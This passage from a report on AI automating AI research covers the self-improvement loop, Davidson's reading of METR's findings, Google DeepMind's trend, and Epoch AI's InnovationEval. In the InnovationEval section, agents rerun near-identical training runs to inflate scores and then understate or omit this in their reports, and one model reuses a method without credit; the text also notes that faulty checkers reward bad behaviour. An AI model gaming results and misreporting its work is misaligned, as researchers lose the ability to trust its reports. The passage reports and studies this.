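2. Models judge attempts that have no automatic test, and look for loopholes in the checkers.
3. Agents make the training code faster, so the same chips can produce more rollouts.
4. Agents read the records of failed runs and rewrite the scaffold to prevent the same failures.
5. The developer trains a new model with the improved environments, code and scaffold, and that model then does the first four jobs better.

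Developers already automate parts of reinforcement learning. GLM-5's team automated much of the work of building environments, and DeepSeek trained V4 to judge attempts itself. But it is easier to build many environments than good ones, and a faulty checker rewards bad behavior, which the next model then learns.

Automatically designed scaffolds improved agents' performance in both *HarnessCompass* and *Reinforcement Building*. However, the gains shrank on new tasks in *HarnessCompass* and could turn into losses with a different model in *Reinforcement Building*. A new model may therefore need a new scaffold, and an agent that can redesign one overnight saves its developer time with every release. Neither experiment had the improved agent design the next scaffold, so neither tested whether the gains would continue.

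The loop does not necessarily make progress accelerate. Suppose each new generation of models makes research 20% faster, but the next improvement of the same size takes 30% more work. Each generation then takes about 8% longer than the last (1.3/1.2 = 1.08). If the next improvement takes only 10% more work, each generation takes about 8% less time than the last (1.1/1.2 = 0.92), and progress accelerates without any additional compute.

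Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages and considers what METR's findings imply for each:

- Better models provide more research labour. Davidson thinks this effect is much stronger than previously expected, because useful labour grew a great deal while the ECI rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.
- More labour produces more research. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless unless compute also grows faster. Compute could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.
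- More research produces better models. If factors other than AI caused some of the acceleration, this stage may be a little stronger than it seemed, because the same effort brought more progress.

The first and third conclusions partly compete. The less AI sped up the research, the easier research must have become, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. Davidson concludes that METR's findings make accelerating progress more likely but are far from overwhelming evidence for it. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

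### Google's steady trend

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because AI also writes most of its production code. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

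If writing code with AI were enough to double the pace of progress, Google should have seen some acceleration. It may have had weaker agents or used them less, or something other than code may have limited its research. A large share of AI-written code is therefore weak evidence that a company's models are improving quickly.

Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in Google's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew quickly that autumn. But only the October statement came with a measured trend, so it deserves more weight until Google publishes newer figures.

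### Can agents do the research themselves?

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested whether agents can carry out a whole research project, from idea to result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

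On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure was 15% after adjusting for running time. Sol seems to have achieved even this small improvement by copying methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' reports overstated their results. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the outcome. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out. A researcher who used these agents would have to check everything they reported, which would offset some of the time saved.

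Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably learned about SDPO during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. No model matched the original paper, even when it had the paper's text, so the agents had difficulty implementing the idea, not only coming up with it.

InnovationEval covers only one method, and matching a person's paper is a demanding standard that most attempts by human researchers would also fail to meet. Owen and Bye add that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. The result is also compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, where agents write code and run experiments but people still choose the questions and judge the answers. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial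 improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with automatic checks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Much of the work left to people requires the kind of judgement that agents have been slowest to acquire.
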